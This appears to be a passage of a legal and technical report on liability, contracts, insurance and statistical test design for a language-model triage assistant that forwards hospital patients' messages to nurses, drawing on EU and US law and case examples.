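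A supplier may know little about the model it has bought for its product. The FDA has suggested that model developers could voluntarily send it confidential files about their models, which it could consult when reviewing products built on those models. Such a file would not authorise the model for any use, and the maker of each device would still have to demonstrate safety and effectiveness (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026).

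Makers have responded by narrowing what their products do. Prof. Valmed limits the sources of its answers and who can use it. UpDoc uses a fixed calculation to set the dose. a2z Radiology AI took another approach. Its software detects 182 findings on CT scans, and a notified body certified it in class IIb. One of the founders said the company had evaluated each finding separately against criteria set in advance. The company does not describe the product as a language model, but its method could help anyone who wants approval for a broad system.

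The hospital's supplier could adapt that method by testing performance on heart attacks, strokes and severe infections separately, so that a good average could not hide a poor result for one of them. But some emergencies are rare. If 1% of the hospital's 4,000 emergencies were sepsis, a year's messages would contain only 40 cases, far too few to show a failure rate of 1 in 1,000.

Alternatively, the supplier could copy UpDoc's design. The language model would turn each message into answers to fixed questions, such as whether the patient has chest pain, and rules written by clinicians would determine which messages go to the nurse. Any message mentioning a symptom the rules did not cover would also go to the nurse. Innolitics considers triage without fixed escalation criteria a poor fit for the route UpDoc took, so these rules might make approval easier.

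The rules would not remove the risk from the language model. If a patient writes "it feels as if someone is sitting on me" and the model records no chest pain, the rules will treat the message as routine even if they work as designed. But the supplier could find out which symptoms the model overlooks by comparing its answers with those of clinicians who had read the same messages.

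## Liability when behaviour fails and no guarantee was given

Suppose a patient writes to a hospital on a Saturday that her chest feels tight and her left arm feels odd. The hospital's language-model assistant classifies the message as routine and replies that someone will be in touch on Monday. That night she has a heart attack that permanently damages her heart. The supplier never promised her anything, and no regulator has found a breach of the EU AI Act. She may still be owed compensation, because a court can judge the assistant by the safety people were entitled to expect from it.

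### Software as a product in the EU

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces the European Union's 1985 product-liability rules and includes software in its definition of a product. Under it, the manufacturer of a defective product must pay for the injuries the defect causes, even if the manufacturer was careful. This comes close to an outcome duty, but it requires a safe product rather than a correct answer to every message.

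The new rules cover products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. Some law firms' guides still say "after 9 December", which the EU corrected in May 2026. The 1985 rules continue to apply to older products, and DLA Piper's *Cross-border Class Actions, Collective Redress, And The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) expects both sets of rules to operate in parallel for about ten years. But Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* warns that a substantial modification or update may bring an older product under the new rules. Replacing a product's language model could be such a change.

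A directive takes effect mainly through national laws, which member states had to pass by 9 December 2026. In June, Jones Day counted only Hungary among the 27 as having done so, and ten others had published drafts. In October, DLA Piper reported significant progress in Germany but only early work in Spain. Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported that Ireland had not published a draft five days before the deadline, although the responsible department expected to meet it. If a country is late, a patient there generally cannot rely on the directive itself against a private company, but courts must interpret existing national law in line with it as far as they can.

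### The patient's claim, element by element

Suppose the supplier first sold the assistant in January 2027, in a country that has passed its law. The patient must prove that she suffered damage, that the assistant was defective and that the defect caused the damage.

Damage is the easiest element to prove. The directive covers personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, and the financial losses that follow from it. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) notes that the directive also removes the earlier financial caps. Only individuals can claim under these rules, so the hospital would have to recover its own losses in another way.

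A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The court must consider all the circumstances, including how the maker presented the product, how people would foreseeably use it and the needs of its intended users. If the product's very purpose is to prevent damage, the court must also consider any failure to fulfil that purpose. The patient's lawyer would rely heavily on that last factor, because the hospital bought the assistant to pick out emergencies.

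The supplier would reply that no triage system catches everything, and that one miss does not make a product defective. It might point out that the instructions for use declared a failure rate of 1 in 1,000. The patient never saw those instructions, and she could argue that a low average failure rate does not excuse an assistant that regularly overlooks people who describe chest pain mildly. The directive does not settle how many misses people must expect. The supplier could also argue that it only gave her incorrect information, and that the directive therefore does not apply, since Matheson points out that it excludes mere digital content. That argument looks weak here, because the software also failed to put her message in the nurse's queue.

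To prove any of this, the patient needs evidence that only the supplier has. Once she has shown that her claim is plausible, for example with the saved conversation and a cardiologist's opinion, the court can order the supplier to disclose relevant evidence. That could include the score the assistant gave her message and the results of tests on similar messages. The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and it can protect trade secrets.

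If the supplier fails to disclose relevant evidence, the court presumes that the assistant was defective. It also does so if the patient shows either of two other things:

- The assistant broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of harm. Once the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems apply, a supplier that skipped the required testing could face this presumption.
- An obvious malfunction caused the damage. Labelling "crushing chest pain, can't breathe" as routine would probably qualify, whereas misreading a vaguer message might not.

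A supplier must disclose only the evidence it has, so it need not produce logs it never kept. But the patient may then be able to rely on another presumption. If technical complexity makes her case excessively difficult to prove, she need only show that a defect, or its link to her injury, is likely.

Causation may be harder to prove. If the assistant was defective and the injury is typical of that defect, the court presumes that the defect caused the injury, but the supplier can rebut this. It might show that the damage was already irreversible when she wrote, or that no nurse would have read the queue before Monday. The second argument would help the supplier only by exposing the hospital to liability.

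| Possible defendant | Basis of the claim | Likely defence |
|---|---|---|
| System provider | It manufactured the assistant and answers for the model inside | The assistant was as safe as people may expect, or earlier treatment would not have helped |
| Model developer | Its model is a defective component | The fault lay in the design of the assistant, such as the score at which it forwards a message |
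| Importer or authorised representative | It answers for a manufacturer based outside the EU | The same as the manufacturer's |
| Hospital | National negligence law, or the directive if it built the assistant or presented itself as the manufacturer | It took reasonable care in choosing and supervising the assistant |

Under the directive, a digital service is a component if a product needs it to perform one of its functions, so a model that the assistant reaches over a network probably qualifies. If both the supplier and the developer are liable, the patient can claim the full amount from either. The supplier also can't reduce what it owes her by blaming the hospital's staffing, although it may try to recover part of the money later.

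A claim against the hospital for carelessness would depend on national law. The European Commission proposed a separate directive on civil liability for AI but withdrew it in 2025 (Micallef Grimaud, 2026, *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*).

### Updates, unknown defects and disclaimers

A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product went on sale. That defence is not available when the defect comes from software within the manufacturer's control, including updates it supplies or allows others to supply. So if the developer replaces the model in June with the supplier's consent, and the new version overlooks chest pain when it is described mildly, the supplier cannot rely on its good test results from March. The supplier can also be liable for failing to provide an update needed to keep the assistant safe.

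Suppliers still have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific and technical knowledge at the time, though countries may restrict it. Not knowing about a defect doesn't excuse a supplier if suitable tests would have found it. Even where the defence is available, a supplier of triage software would struggle to use it, because Basu and colleagues have already published evidence that language models overlook hazards in patients' messages.

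No contract term can limit or exclude liability to the injured patient. The supplier and the hospital may agree on a cap between themselves, but it doesn't bind her. A sentence in the patient portal such as "we accept no responsibility for the assistant's replies" would have no effect on her claim under the directive. A clear instruction to call an ambulance for chest pain doesn't exclude liability either, but it affects the safety that users can expect, and a court may reduce her compensation if she was at fault in ignoring it. That defence would be weaker if the assistant had told her to wait until Monday.

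### Whether a chatbot is a product in the US

US product-liability law traditionally applies to products and not to services, and it varies by state. American courts therefore have to decide whether software is a product, a question the EU settled by legislation. A claimant can also sue for negligence, but must then show that the company failed to take reasonable care.

The leading ruling is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Google and the company behind the companion chatbot app Character.AI after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims continue. According to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*, the judge treated the app as a product for claims about faults in its design, but not for claims about the ideas it conveyed or how it expressed them. Winston & Strawn's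 *Is an AI Chatbot a "Product"?* (2025) adds that Google could be liable as a component maker.

The ruling therefore lets a claimant challenge how the company designed the app, even though the harm reached the user through words, but it does not make everything a chatbot writes a product. The company also argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech covered the chatbot's output. The judge was not prepared to hold at that stage that the output was speech (National Law Review, *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived*, 2026).

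In the hospital's case, the patient's lawyer would try to base the claim on design choices, such as setting too high a threshold for forwarding messages or leaving out a check for heart attack symptoms. A claim based only on the sentence "someone will be in touch on Monday" would be closer to an objection to content.

No jury tested this reasoning. The judge had decided only whether the allegations, if true, could support a claim. In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle, and the court dismissed the case, giving the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or seek to reopen the case (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026). The companies also agreed to settle several other families' lawsuits (Nolan, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*, 2026).

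*Raine v. OpenAI* has produced less law so far. The parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued in California in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had helped him plan his suicide. Their claims include strict product liability and negligence (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, 2025). OpenAI replied that Adam had shown risk factors for years before he used ChatGPT and that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide*, 2025). It also blamed his "misuse" and cited its terms of use, which forbid users to ask for advice on self-harm (Thubron, *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*).

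In February 2026 a judge granted a petition to coordinate twelve such cases, including *Raine*, and put them on hold until a trial judge was assigned, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). OpenAI has called ChatGPT a "software based service" in that litigation. In May, National Law Review still listed the choice between product and service as unsettled. In a Florida federal case over a mass shooting, OpenAI told the court in October that ChatGPT can't be considered a product, Field (2026) reports in *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. In November it asked the court to dismiss the amended claims as well, according to Mathur-Ashton's *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail* (2026).

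Recent litigation over social media supports the distinction between design and content. Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation* (2026) describes a California order of June 2026 that upheld a jury verdict against Meta and YouTube because the platforms' design had harmed a young user. Meta expects to win on appeal, so this argument could still fail.

The nearest real parallel to the hospital's patient is a Florida pastor who has sued OpenAI in California. He alleges that ChatGPT's medical advice led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the arteries of the lungs (Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*). His case may be harder than hers in one respect, because OpenAI can argue that he chose to use a general chatbot for medical advice, whereas the hospital would have invited its patients to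 describe their symptoms.

### What the deployer's chatbot tells its customers

*Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a Canadian case decided in February 2024, shows how a deployer can become liable without any ruling on whether software is a product. A customer had asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares after his grandmother died, and it told him he could apply for the discount after buying his ticket. Another page on the website gave the correct policy, which did not allow this, and Air Canada refused the refund.

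Air Canada argued, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected this argument. It found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that the customer had no duty to check one part of the website against another. It awarded the customer C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

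The tribunal handles small claims and its decisions do not bind other courts, but its reasoning would make it hard for the hospital to argue that a patient should have distrusted the assistant's reply because a different page listed the symptoms of a heart attack. Whether the hospital could then recover its costs from the supplier would depend on their contract.

### When an advertised figure becomes a promise

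Suppliers often state how accurate their products are, even when they refuse to guarantee that accuracy in a contract. Regulators can treat such a statement as a factual claim that needs evidence. In the US, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which is the federal consumer-protection agency, and the Texas attorney general have done so under general laws against deception.

| Company | Advertised claim | Regulator's objection | Remedy |
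|---|---|---|---|
| Pieces Technologies, which summarised patient records for hospitals | "Severe hallucination rate" below 1 in 100,000 | The Texas attorney general alleged that the figure was probably inaccurate and might have deceived hospitals | A 2024 settlement requiring Pieces to explain how it defines and calculates such figures, or have an independent auditor assess them, and to warn customers of known risks |
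| DoNotPay, which sold automated legal help | "The world's first robot lawyer" | The FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether its output matched a human lawyer's | A final order in 2025 to pay $193,000, notify past subscribers and stop making such claims without evidence |
| Workado, which sold a detector of AI-written text | 98% accuracy | The FTC cited tests showing 53% accuracy on general text | A final order in 2025 to keep evidence for accuracy claims, notify customers and report on compliance |

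Pieces' figure was one-hundredth of the hospital's limit of 1 in 1,000. A hallucination is a statement the model has made up, and the count of severe ones depends on who decides what is severe. One doctor might consider an invented drug allergy in a summary severe, while another might consider it a nuisance. The settlement therefore focuses on definitions and methods. Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no penalty.

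Workado's mistake is easier to repeat by accident. The FTC alleged that the company trained its detector on academic writing but sold it for text of all kinds. The hospital's supplier would take a similar risk if it measured its failure rate on scripted English messages and then advertised that rate without stating those conditions.

None of these remedies required the software to perform as advertised. A company could comply by withdrawing the figure, which would leave hospitals with less information. The EU AI Act limits this option by requiring providers of high-risk systems to declare the systems' accuracy.

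State attorneys general are now applying similar reasoning to broader assurances. Eight of them sued OpenAI in separate but coordinated cases on 14 October 2026 (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). They mainly allege that the company claimed without basis that its products were safe. They also object to claims that ChatGPT is generally "trustworthy and reliable", which will be harder to test against evidence than a figure of 98%.

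### Whether liability can replace a specified guarantee

If suppliers have to pay for the harm their systems cause, perhaps nobody needs to specify how those systems must behave. Suppose an assistant misses 40 emergencies a year, ten of those patients suffer lasting injury, and each injury costs €200,000. A supplier that paid for these injuries would owe €2 million. A second classifier that halved the misses for €500,000 a year would reduce that bill by €1 million, so the supplier would install it without being told to. The supplier would also look for dangers that no legislator or hospital had thought to mention.

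Bloomberg Law's *Trump's Order Can't Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability* argues that liability for design already gives US courts a role in shaping AI accountability. Micallef Grimaud says the EU has moved in the opposite direction, from liability reform towards rules that companies must follow in advance.

The calculation holds only if injured patients claim and win. If two of the ten succeed, the supplier owes €400,000, and halving the misses would save it only €200,000, so leaving the classifier out would be cheaper. Some patients will never learn that software read their message, and others will be unable to show that earlier treatment would have helped. The directive's presumptions should help with proof, but they won't help a patient who never suspects a fault.

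Compensation also comes after the injury and cannot repair a damaged heart. If the assistant missed four emergencies a year, the hospital's limit, most might end without lasting harm, and the supplier could go years without a claim. The lack of claims could mean that the assistant is safe or that the supplier has been lucky. A test before release would show the hospital whether the assistant is safe before patients depended on it.

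A small supplier may be unable to pay. Compensation for one death or severe disability could exceed the supplier's worth, so its owners have little to lose beyond that point. The directive allows member states to use compensation schemes for victims of insolvent companies, but does not require them to create any. The patient might still recover compensation from the model's developer if the model was defective, but not if the fault lay only in the supplier's design.

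Liability, like the companion-chatbot laws, encourages excessive caution, because patients sue over missed emergencies and rarely over false alarms. The hospital would still have to use its contract to limit false alarms.

Compulsory insurance would help with small suppliers, since the patient could be paid even if the company went bankrupt. But an insurer would want to know how often the assistant misses an emergency before setting a premium, so the supplier would still have to measure that rate.

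## Writing and reading the contract

No law discussed so far sets a maximum failure rate for the hospital's assistant. If the hospital wants its limit of 1 missed emergency in 1,000 to bind the supplier, it has to put that limit in the contract. Before agreeing, the supplier will want to know how much of the risk it can pass on to the model's developer, and under the standard terms of OpenAI and Anthropic it can pass on almost none.

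### What developers promise in their standard terms

Under its *Commercial Terms of Service*, Anthropic supplies the model's output "as is" and disclaims any warranty that it is accurate or complete. The customer has to judge whether the output suits its purpose, and must warn its own users to check factual statements before relying on them. In the May 2025 version of its services agreement, OpenAI warranted that its services would match their documentation in all material respects, but it did not guarantee accuracy. That warranty helps a customer when a documented function stops working, but a missed heart attack would not breach it unless the documentation included a promise about triage.

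OpenAI updated the agreement in December 2025, according to ConductAtlas (2026), a website that tracks changes to companies' terms. The site's August 2026 copy shows that OpenAI still excluded liability for indirect losses. The table combines the May 2025 agreement with OpenAI's newer published policies, so a supplier should check the current agreement before signing.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
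| Promise about the accuracy of output | None | None |
| Usual limit on what the developer pays | The customer's payments over the previous 12 months | The customer's fees over the previous 12 months |
| Outsiders' claims that the developer covers | Infringement of intellectual property | Infringement of intellectual property |
| Medical use | Services "not intended" for diagnosis or treatment | A qualified person must review medical advice and triage decisions |
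| Stated notice before withdrawing a model | At least six months for most models | At least 60 days |

If the supplier pays a developer €20,000 a year and has to pay a patient €200,000 in compensation, it would normally recover no more than €20,000 from the developer, even if it could show that the developer broke the contract.

The developers also offer indemnities, which are promises to defend a customer against an outsider's claim and pay any damages. These cover intellectual property claims, such as an allegation that the output copies someone's book, but not a patient's claim for injury. Clifford Chance's *Agentic AI* (2026) describes the same gap in technology contracts generally, where customers often have no clear way to recover the cost of claims over an AI system's actions.

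The customer also gives indemnities, and these can be more dangerous to it. OpenAI's 2025 agreement required customers to cover third-party claims related to the applications they build, and the usual limit on liability did not apply. Anthropic requires customers to cover claims related to their inputs or to breaches of its usage policy, also without the limit. If an injured patient sued the model's developer, the customer might therefore have to pay the developer's bill, provided the clause holds up under the law that governs the contract.

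Some software firms pass the developer's disclaimer on to their customers. Law Insider's *Common use of Anthropic Clause in Contracts* reproduces a clause from three software agreements that binds the customer to Anthropic's terms and repeats the warning about unchecked facts. If the hospital signed such a clause alongside a promised failure rate, the supplier could argue that the disclaimer overrides the promise, so the contract should state that the promised rate takes priority.

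### Whether the terms allow triage

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* treats both interpreting a person's symptoms for triage and setting triage priority as high-risk. A qualified person must meaningfully review the model's recommendation before it reaches someone who might rely on it or is used to carry out a decision. The person affected must also be told that AI was involved.

The hospital's design does not appear to meet the first condition, because no nurse reviews the messages the assistant answers as routine. If a nurse reviewed every message, the assistant would save much less work.

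The policy exempts systems that apply a fixed rule "where the model exercises no judgment about the individual". A supplier's model might only extract symptoms, while clinicians' rules decide which messages to forward. Deciding whether "it feels as if someone is sitting on me" means chest pain is still a judgement about that patient, so the supplier should get Anthropic's written agreement before relying on the exemption.

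OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) are less specific. They state that the services are not intended for diagnosing or treating any health condition, and they make the customer responsible for complying with the law in any medical use. This is not clearly a ban, but it lets OpenAI argue that the supplier chose the medical purpose, which matters if a patient later claims that the model was a defective component. OpenAI also sells ChatGPT for Healthcare, but its users must exercise independent professional judgement and not rely primarily on the output.

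A supplier can also lose permission during the contract. Anthropic can change its commercial terms on 30 days' notice, and sooner if the law changes. Its current usage policy took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas. An earlier update from Anthropic had limited the high-risk requirements to consumer-facing output, so a tool that ranks patients only for hospital staff might have become subject to them since. A supplier that promises the hospital five years of service on these terms is taking a considerable risk.

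### How long the same model will be available

A tested failure rate applies only to the model version tested, and developers decide when to withdraw a version. In *Model deprecations*, Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before retiring publicly released models. Within that time, the supplier would have to adapt its instructions to the replacement, rerun the triage test, have clinicians grade the results and correct any problems.

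OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it shuts down a generally available model, unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster withdrawal. But in October 2026 it gave three months' notice that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 would shut down in January 2027. A customer complained on OpenAI's forum that the company had not given the required notice. OpenAI says some developers may be able to keep using a model after its shutdown date by buying dedicated capacity. A supplier of medical software should ask for this option in advance.

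Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's and other companies' models through its cloud service, normally keeps a generally available model in service for 18 months and commits to not changing its weights during that time. It names the replacement only 90 to 120 days before the old model's retirement, gives customers at least 60 days' notice of the retirement and does not grant extensions.

Under Microsoft's standard arrangements, a customer's software can move to the replacement model automatically, even if the supplier has not tested that model. The supplier can switch this off, but the service then stops working on the retirement date. Switching it off is safer for triage if the supplier has arranged for every message to go to a nurse when the model does not respond.

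### What buyers negotiate

Buyers with enough money at stake can get more than the standard terms. Morgan Lewis' *Negotiating AI Provisions in Commercial and Technology Contracts* reports that more deals now include accuracy thresholds, performance benchmarks and duties to remedy output that falls short. Buyers also ask for rights to audit the supplier. Clifford Chance suggests negotiating for access to logs, explanations of what a system did and the power to suspend it, but warns that buyers of off-the-shelf tools may have no room to negotiate. These are lawyers' accounts of the deals they see, and neither firm measured how often buyers get such terms.

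Some of these commitments are service levels, measurable standards that a service must meet throughout the contract. Software contracts have long used them for availability, such as a maximum number of hours offline. A service level for quality is harder to write, because server logs record availability but clinicians have to judge whether a message was an emergency.

Morgan Lewis' *AI Deliverables and Liability* proposes allocating each risk to the party that controls it. The vendor would be responsible for building and testing what the contract specifies, and the customer for its own data, instructions and later changes. The first remedy would be to correct the fault, and the vendor's liability for ordinary defects would be capped. The firm argues that a vendor responsible for every consequence becomes an insurer of decisions it does not control.

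That is a fair division between the hospital and its supplier, but it makes the supplier responsible for a model it does not control. The supplier warrants the model's accuracy to the hospital, while the developer's standard terms give the supplier no matching warranty. A supplier that cannot negotiate better terms has to account for the gap in its price, its insurance or how much it promises the hospital.

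### A bad clause and a workable one

The hospital's first draft might read: "The supplier guarantees that the assistant shall not miss emergencies." The first missed emergency would put the supplier in breach, so a careful supplier would refuse to sign. A less careful one might sign with no prospect of complying. The clause would also let the supplier comply by forwarding all 200,000 messages. After a failure, the parties would have no agreed way to decide whether the message had described an emergency or what the supplier owed the hospital.

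The version below breaks the promise into parts that the parties can check. Its figures are invented, except for the hospital's own limit. A lawyer would have to adapt the wording to local law.

| Element | Workable wording | Dispute it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Operating conditions | "This warranty covers messages that adult patients type in English into the hospital's portal, however vague or misspelt. The assistant shall forward all other messages to a nurse." | The supplier blames a miss on a message in Polish or on bad spelling |
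| Metric | "The assistant shall fail to forward no more than 1 in 1,000 emergencies, and shall forward no more than 5% of routine messages. Forwarding means placing a message in the nurse's queue within one minute." | The supplier declares 98% accuracy, or meets the limit by forwarding everything |
| Test set | "The hospital shall draw the number of messages stated in Annex A at random from the previous 24 months. The supplier shall not see them before the test." | The supplier tests on easy messages or on ones it used to develop the assistant |
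| Grading | "Two emergency physicians independent of both parties shall label each message without seeing the assistant's decision. A third shall settle disagreements. An emergency is a condition that needs medical assessment within two hours." | Each side calls its own doctor after a miss |
| Version | "The warranty applies to the model, instructions and forwarding threshold listed in Annex B. If any of them changes, the assistant shall forward every message until it has passed the test again." | The supplier relies on March's results for a model installed in June |
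| Period | "The warranty lasts for 12 months from the first passed test. The supplier shall repeat the test on new messages after six months." | The parties disagree about whether one good result binds the supplier indefinitely |
| Remedy | "If the assistant fails a test, the supplier shall correct it within 30 days and pay for the extra nursing time. If it fails again, the hospital may end the contract and recover that year's fees." | The hospital proves a breach but cannot show what it lost |
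| Exclusions | "The supplier is not in breach if the hospital altered the settings without its consent or failed to read the queue. Annex C covers deliberate attacks." | The supplier answers for staffing, or treats a hidden malicious instruction as an ordinary miss |

Annex A needs enough messages to show a miss rate as low as 1 in 1,000, and a rule for deciding how many misses count as a fail. Without that rule, the supplier would claim success after catching all of 50 emergencies, even though an assistant that misses 1 in 100 would do the same more often than not.

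Under the clause, whether the supplier is in breach depends on the test result, not on the number of emergencies missed in a year. An assistant with a true miss rate of 1 in 1,000 emergencies would miss four a year on average, but by chance it would miss five or more in about 37% of years. A clause that allowed only four misses in any year would therefore often penalise a supplier whose assistant was as good as promised. The hospital could choose a fixed annual limit, but the supplier would need a much better assistant to meet it reliably, and would charge more for it.

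The annual count is also hard to use in practice, because nobody sees most misses. Nurses checking a 5% sample of the messages the assistant didn't forward would find about one miss every five years if it missed four emergencies a year, and about ten a year if it missed 200. The hospital can therefore use sampling to detect that the assistant has become much worse, but not to confirm the promised rate. The contract could let the hospital demand an early test when sampling suggests such a decline.

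Exclusions need care, since one careless phrase can cancel the warranty. Morgan Lewis suggests excluding claims that result from customer-supplied inputs, which makes sense when a customer gives an analyst the wrong sales figures. But in the hospital's contract, every patient message is a customer-supplied input, so the supplier could use the phrase to escape responsibility for any miss. The exclusion should name the inputs it covers, such as a corrupted file.

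The remedy covers the hospital's extra costs but does not compensate patients, whose claims against the supplier do not depend on the contract. The hospital may want a separate indemnity for claims that patients bring against it, with a limit higher than the annual fee. It should also ask the supplier to keep the assistant's logs for several years, because without them the parties may be unable to establish why a message did not reach the queue.

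### What the US government demands as a buyer

Government purchasing rules show how a buyer with unusual bargaining power writes such demands. Memorandum M-25-22, which the Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025, sets out how federal agencies should buy AI. It encourages agencies to use performance-based contracts, keep testing products after purchase, and require vendors to give notice before adding new AI features. Like its companion M-25-21, which covers agencies' use of AI, it leaves the acceptable failure rate for each purchase to the agency.

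M-26-04, from December 2025, comes closer to prescribing what a language model may write. It requires agencies to buy only models that follow two "unbiased AI" principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Truth-seeking includes factual accuracy and acknowledging uncertainty. On neutrality, the presidential order behind the memorandum gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of a dogma that a model should not favour. The order also provides for a vendor to pay for removing its model if an agency ends the contract over an uncorrected breach of these terms.

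Vendors show compliance mainly with documents. An agency must obtain the vendor's acceptable-use policy, a description of the model or its data, and guidance for users. Users must also have a way to report outputs that break the principles. Agencies can ask for more, such as the results of the vendor's own bias tests, but the memorandum sets no common test or pass mark. An agency can easily check whether a vendor supplied the documents, but readers may disagree about whether an answer on a disputed historical event is neutral. A vendor that lost a contract over such an answer could reasonably object that nobody had defined the standard.

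The General Services Administration, which arranges purchasing for many federal agencies, published a draft AI clause in March 2026. The draft repeated the unbiased-AI principles and would have given agencies the right to use a vendor's AI for any lawful purpose. It would also have barred the AI from refusing requests because of the vendor's discretionary policies. An agency could test compliance with the refusal rule by sending a set of lawful requests and counting refusals, much as the Chinese standard does with questions a model must answer. Because the clause was a draft, a vendor should check whether its own contract includes these terms.

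### When the customer and the developer want opposite commitments

The hospital and its supplier both want the assistant to catch emergencies and negotiate over how reliably it must do so. The US defence department and Anthropic disagreed instead about permitted uses, as the department wanted to use the model for any lawful purpose and Anthropic insisted on contractual limits. According to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy* (2026), the company refused to remove its bans on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and on 27 February 2026 the department designated it a supply-chain risk to national security. Such a designation can restrict what federal contracting officers buy.

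Other buyers and developers will recognise each side's reason. A military customer does not want a private company to decide which lawful operations it may carry out, and it does not want to find out during an operation that the software will not respond. A developer may believe that its model is too unreliable for some uses, or that a use is wrong even where the law permits it. Better testing could narrow the disagreement about reliability, but it would not settle who should decide which uses are acceptable.

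Anthropic challenged the designation in court, and an agency or contractor should check the designation's current legal status before acting on it. Anthropic's current usage policy still bans developing weapons and tracking people without their consent. The policy also lets the company agree different restrictions with some government customers if Anthropic judges the safeguards adequate.

A milder version of this conflict could arise at the hospital if the model refuses to discuss a message about a patient's overdose. The hospital wants that message in the nurse's queue whatever the model replies, so the contract should require the assistant to forward any message the model refuses to process.

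### Insurance against underperformance

A supplier that cannot pass its risk to the developer may be able to pass some of it to an insurer. Since 2018, the German reinsurer Munich Re has offered cover for AI that performs worse than promised. It examines how the system was built and tested before agreeing a performance level and a price. In 2025, the Canadian company Armilla launched a policy with insurers at Lloyd's of London that covers legal claims from AI errors, but only if the system's performance has fallen below the level measured at the start. In an example reported at the launch, a chatbot whose accuracy had dropped from 95% to 85% could qualify.

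Under that kind of policy, a single missed heart attack might not lead to a payment if the assistant was still performing as well as when the insurer assessed it. The supplier should compare the policy's trigger with its warranty to the hospital. If the warranty depends on the share of emergencies missed and the policy on overall accuracy, the supplier could breach the warranty without triggering a payment.

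Ordinary business insurance may not fill the gap. Since January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard wording for US insurers, has offered them optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. The US insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a broader exclusion, which applies to any use of AI, for some professional and management policies. A supplier may have bought its policy before it added a language model to its product, so it should check the exclusions at the next renewal.

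Insurance, like a promised refund, determines who bears a loss after the assistant has failed. As with liability, a supplier has little reason to fix the assistant if paying for its failures is cheaper, and even less if an insurer pays. An insurer can counter this by running its own tests of the assistant, making the supplier pay part of each loss, or raising the premium after a claim. These measures reduce missed emergencies only if they lead the supplier to change the assistant, for example by lowering the forwarding threshold.

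## Turning a duty into a claim that tests can support

The hospital's contract leaves it to Annex A to set how many emergencies the test must contain and how many of them the assistant may miss and still pass. The parties can calculate both numbers once they have agreed what the test should show. The calculation gives an upper confidence bound, the highest failure rate compatible with the test results at a chosen confidence level, here 95%.

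A supplier can use the same procedure for a contractual warranty and for the EU AI Act's duty to test against a threshold set in advance.

1. Name the behaviour precisely enough for two people to agree, in most cases, whether it occurred, as the hospital's contract does by defining "forwarding".
2. State the operating conditions, such as typed English messages from adult patients, and list the model version, instructions and settings.
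3. Choose the tolerated failure rate and the confidence, here 1 in 1,000 and 95%.
4. Fix the number of cases and the number of failures allowed before anyone sees a result.
5. Draw the cases at random from real use.
6. Run each case once, with the settings of the live system, and have independent people grade the results.
7. Count the failures and compute the bound. The test supports the claim if the bound is no higher than the tolerated rate.

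The hospital could then say, with 95% confidence, that this version of the assistant misses at most 1 in 1,000 emergencies among typed English messages like those it received from adults over the past two years. A test can support this claim, which is much narrower than "the assistant recognises emergencies".

### Who should choose the tolerated rate

The hospital should choose the rate, because it knows what happens to a patient whose message nobody reads. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, explain that the target for a computer should come from a risk analysis of the larger system around it. One of their examples is the limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flying hours for critical aircraft systems. Even at that limit, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of at least one such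 failure.

If one miss in ten caused lasting harm, the hospital's limit of four misses a year would allow about one such injury every two and a half years. Whether that is tolerable depends partly on how well the staff do now. If nurses overlook 1 emergency in 200, an assistant performing at the limit would be a large improvement, but if they overlook 1 in 5,000, it would make patients less safe. The hospital should also consider what else might catch a miss, such as a follow-up call the next morning, and how many false alarms its nurses can handle.

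The supplier can say what rate is achievable and at what price, but it benefits from a loose limit. Under the EU AI Act, the provider formally sets the threshold, and can defend the figure more easily if it comes from the hospital's own analysis. Clinicians and patients' representatives should take part, since patients bear the risk.

The hospital also chooses the confidence level. At 95%, it accepts a 5% chance of passing an assistant whose true miss rate is exactly at the limit. Lowering that chance to 1% would raise the smallest possible test from 2,995 emergencies to 4,603.

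### How many cases the test needs

Suppose the assistant misses a share p of all emergencies. It catches any one emergency with probability 1 − p, so it catches n independent emergencies in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper 95% bound is the value of p at which a perfect result would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

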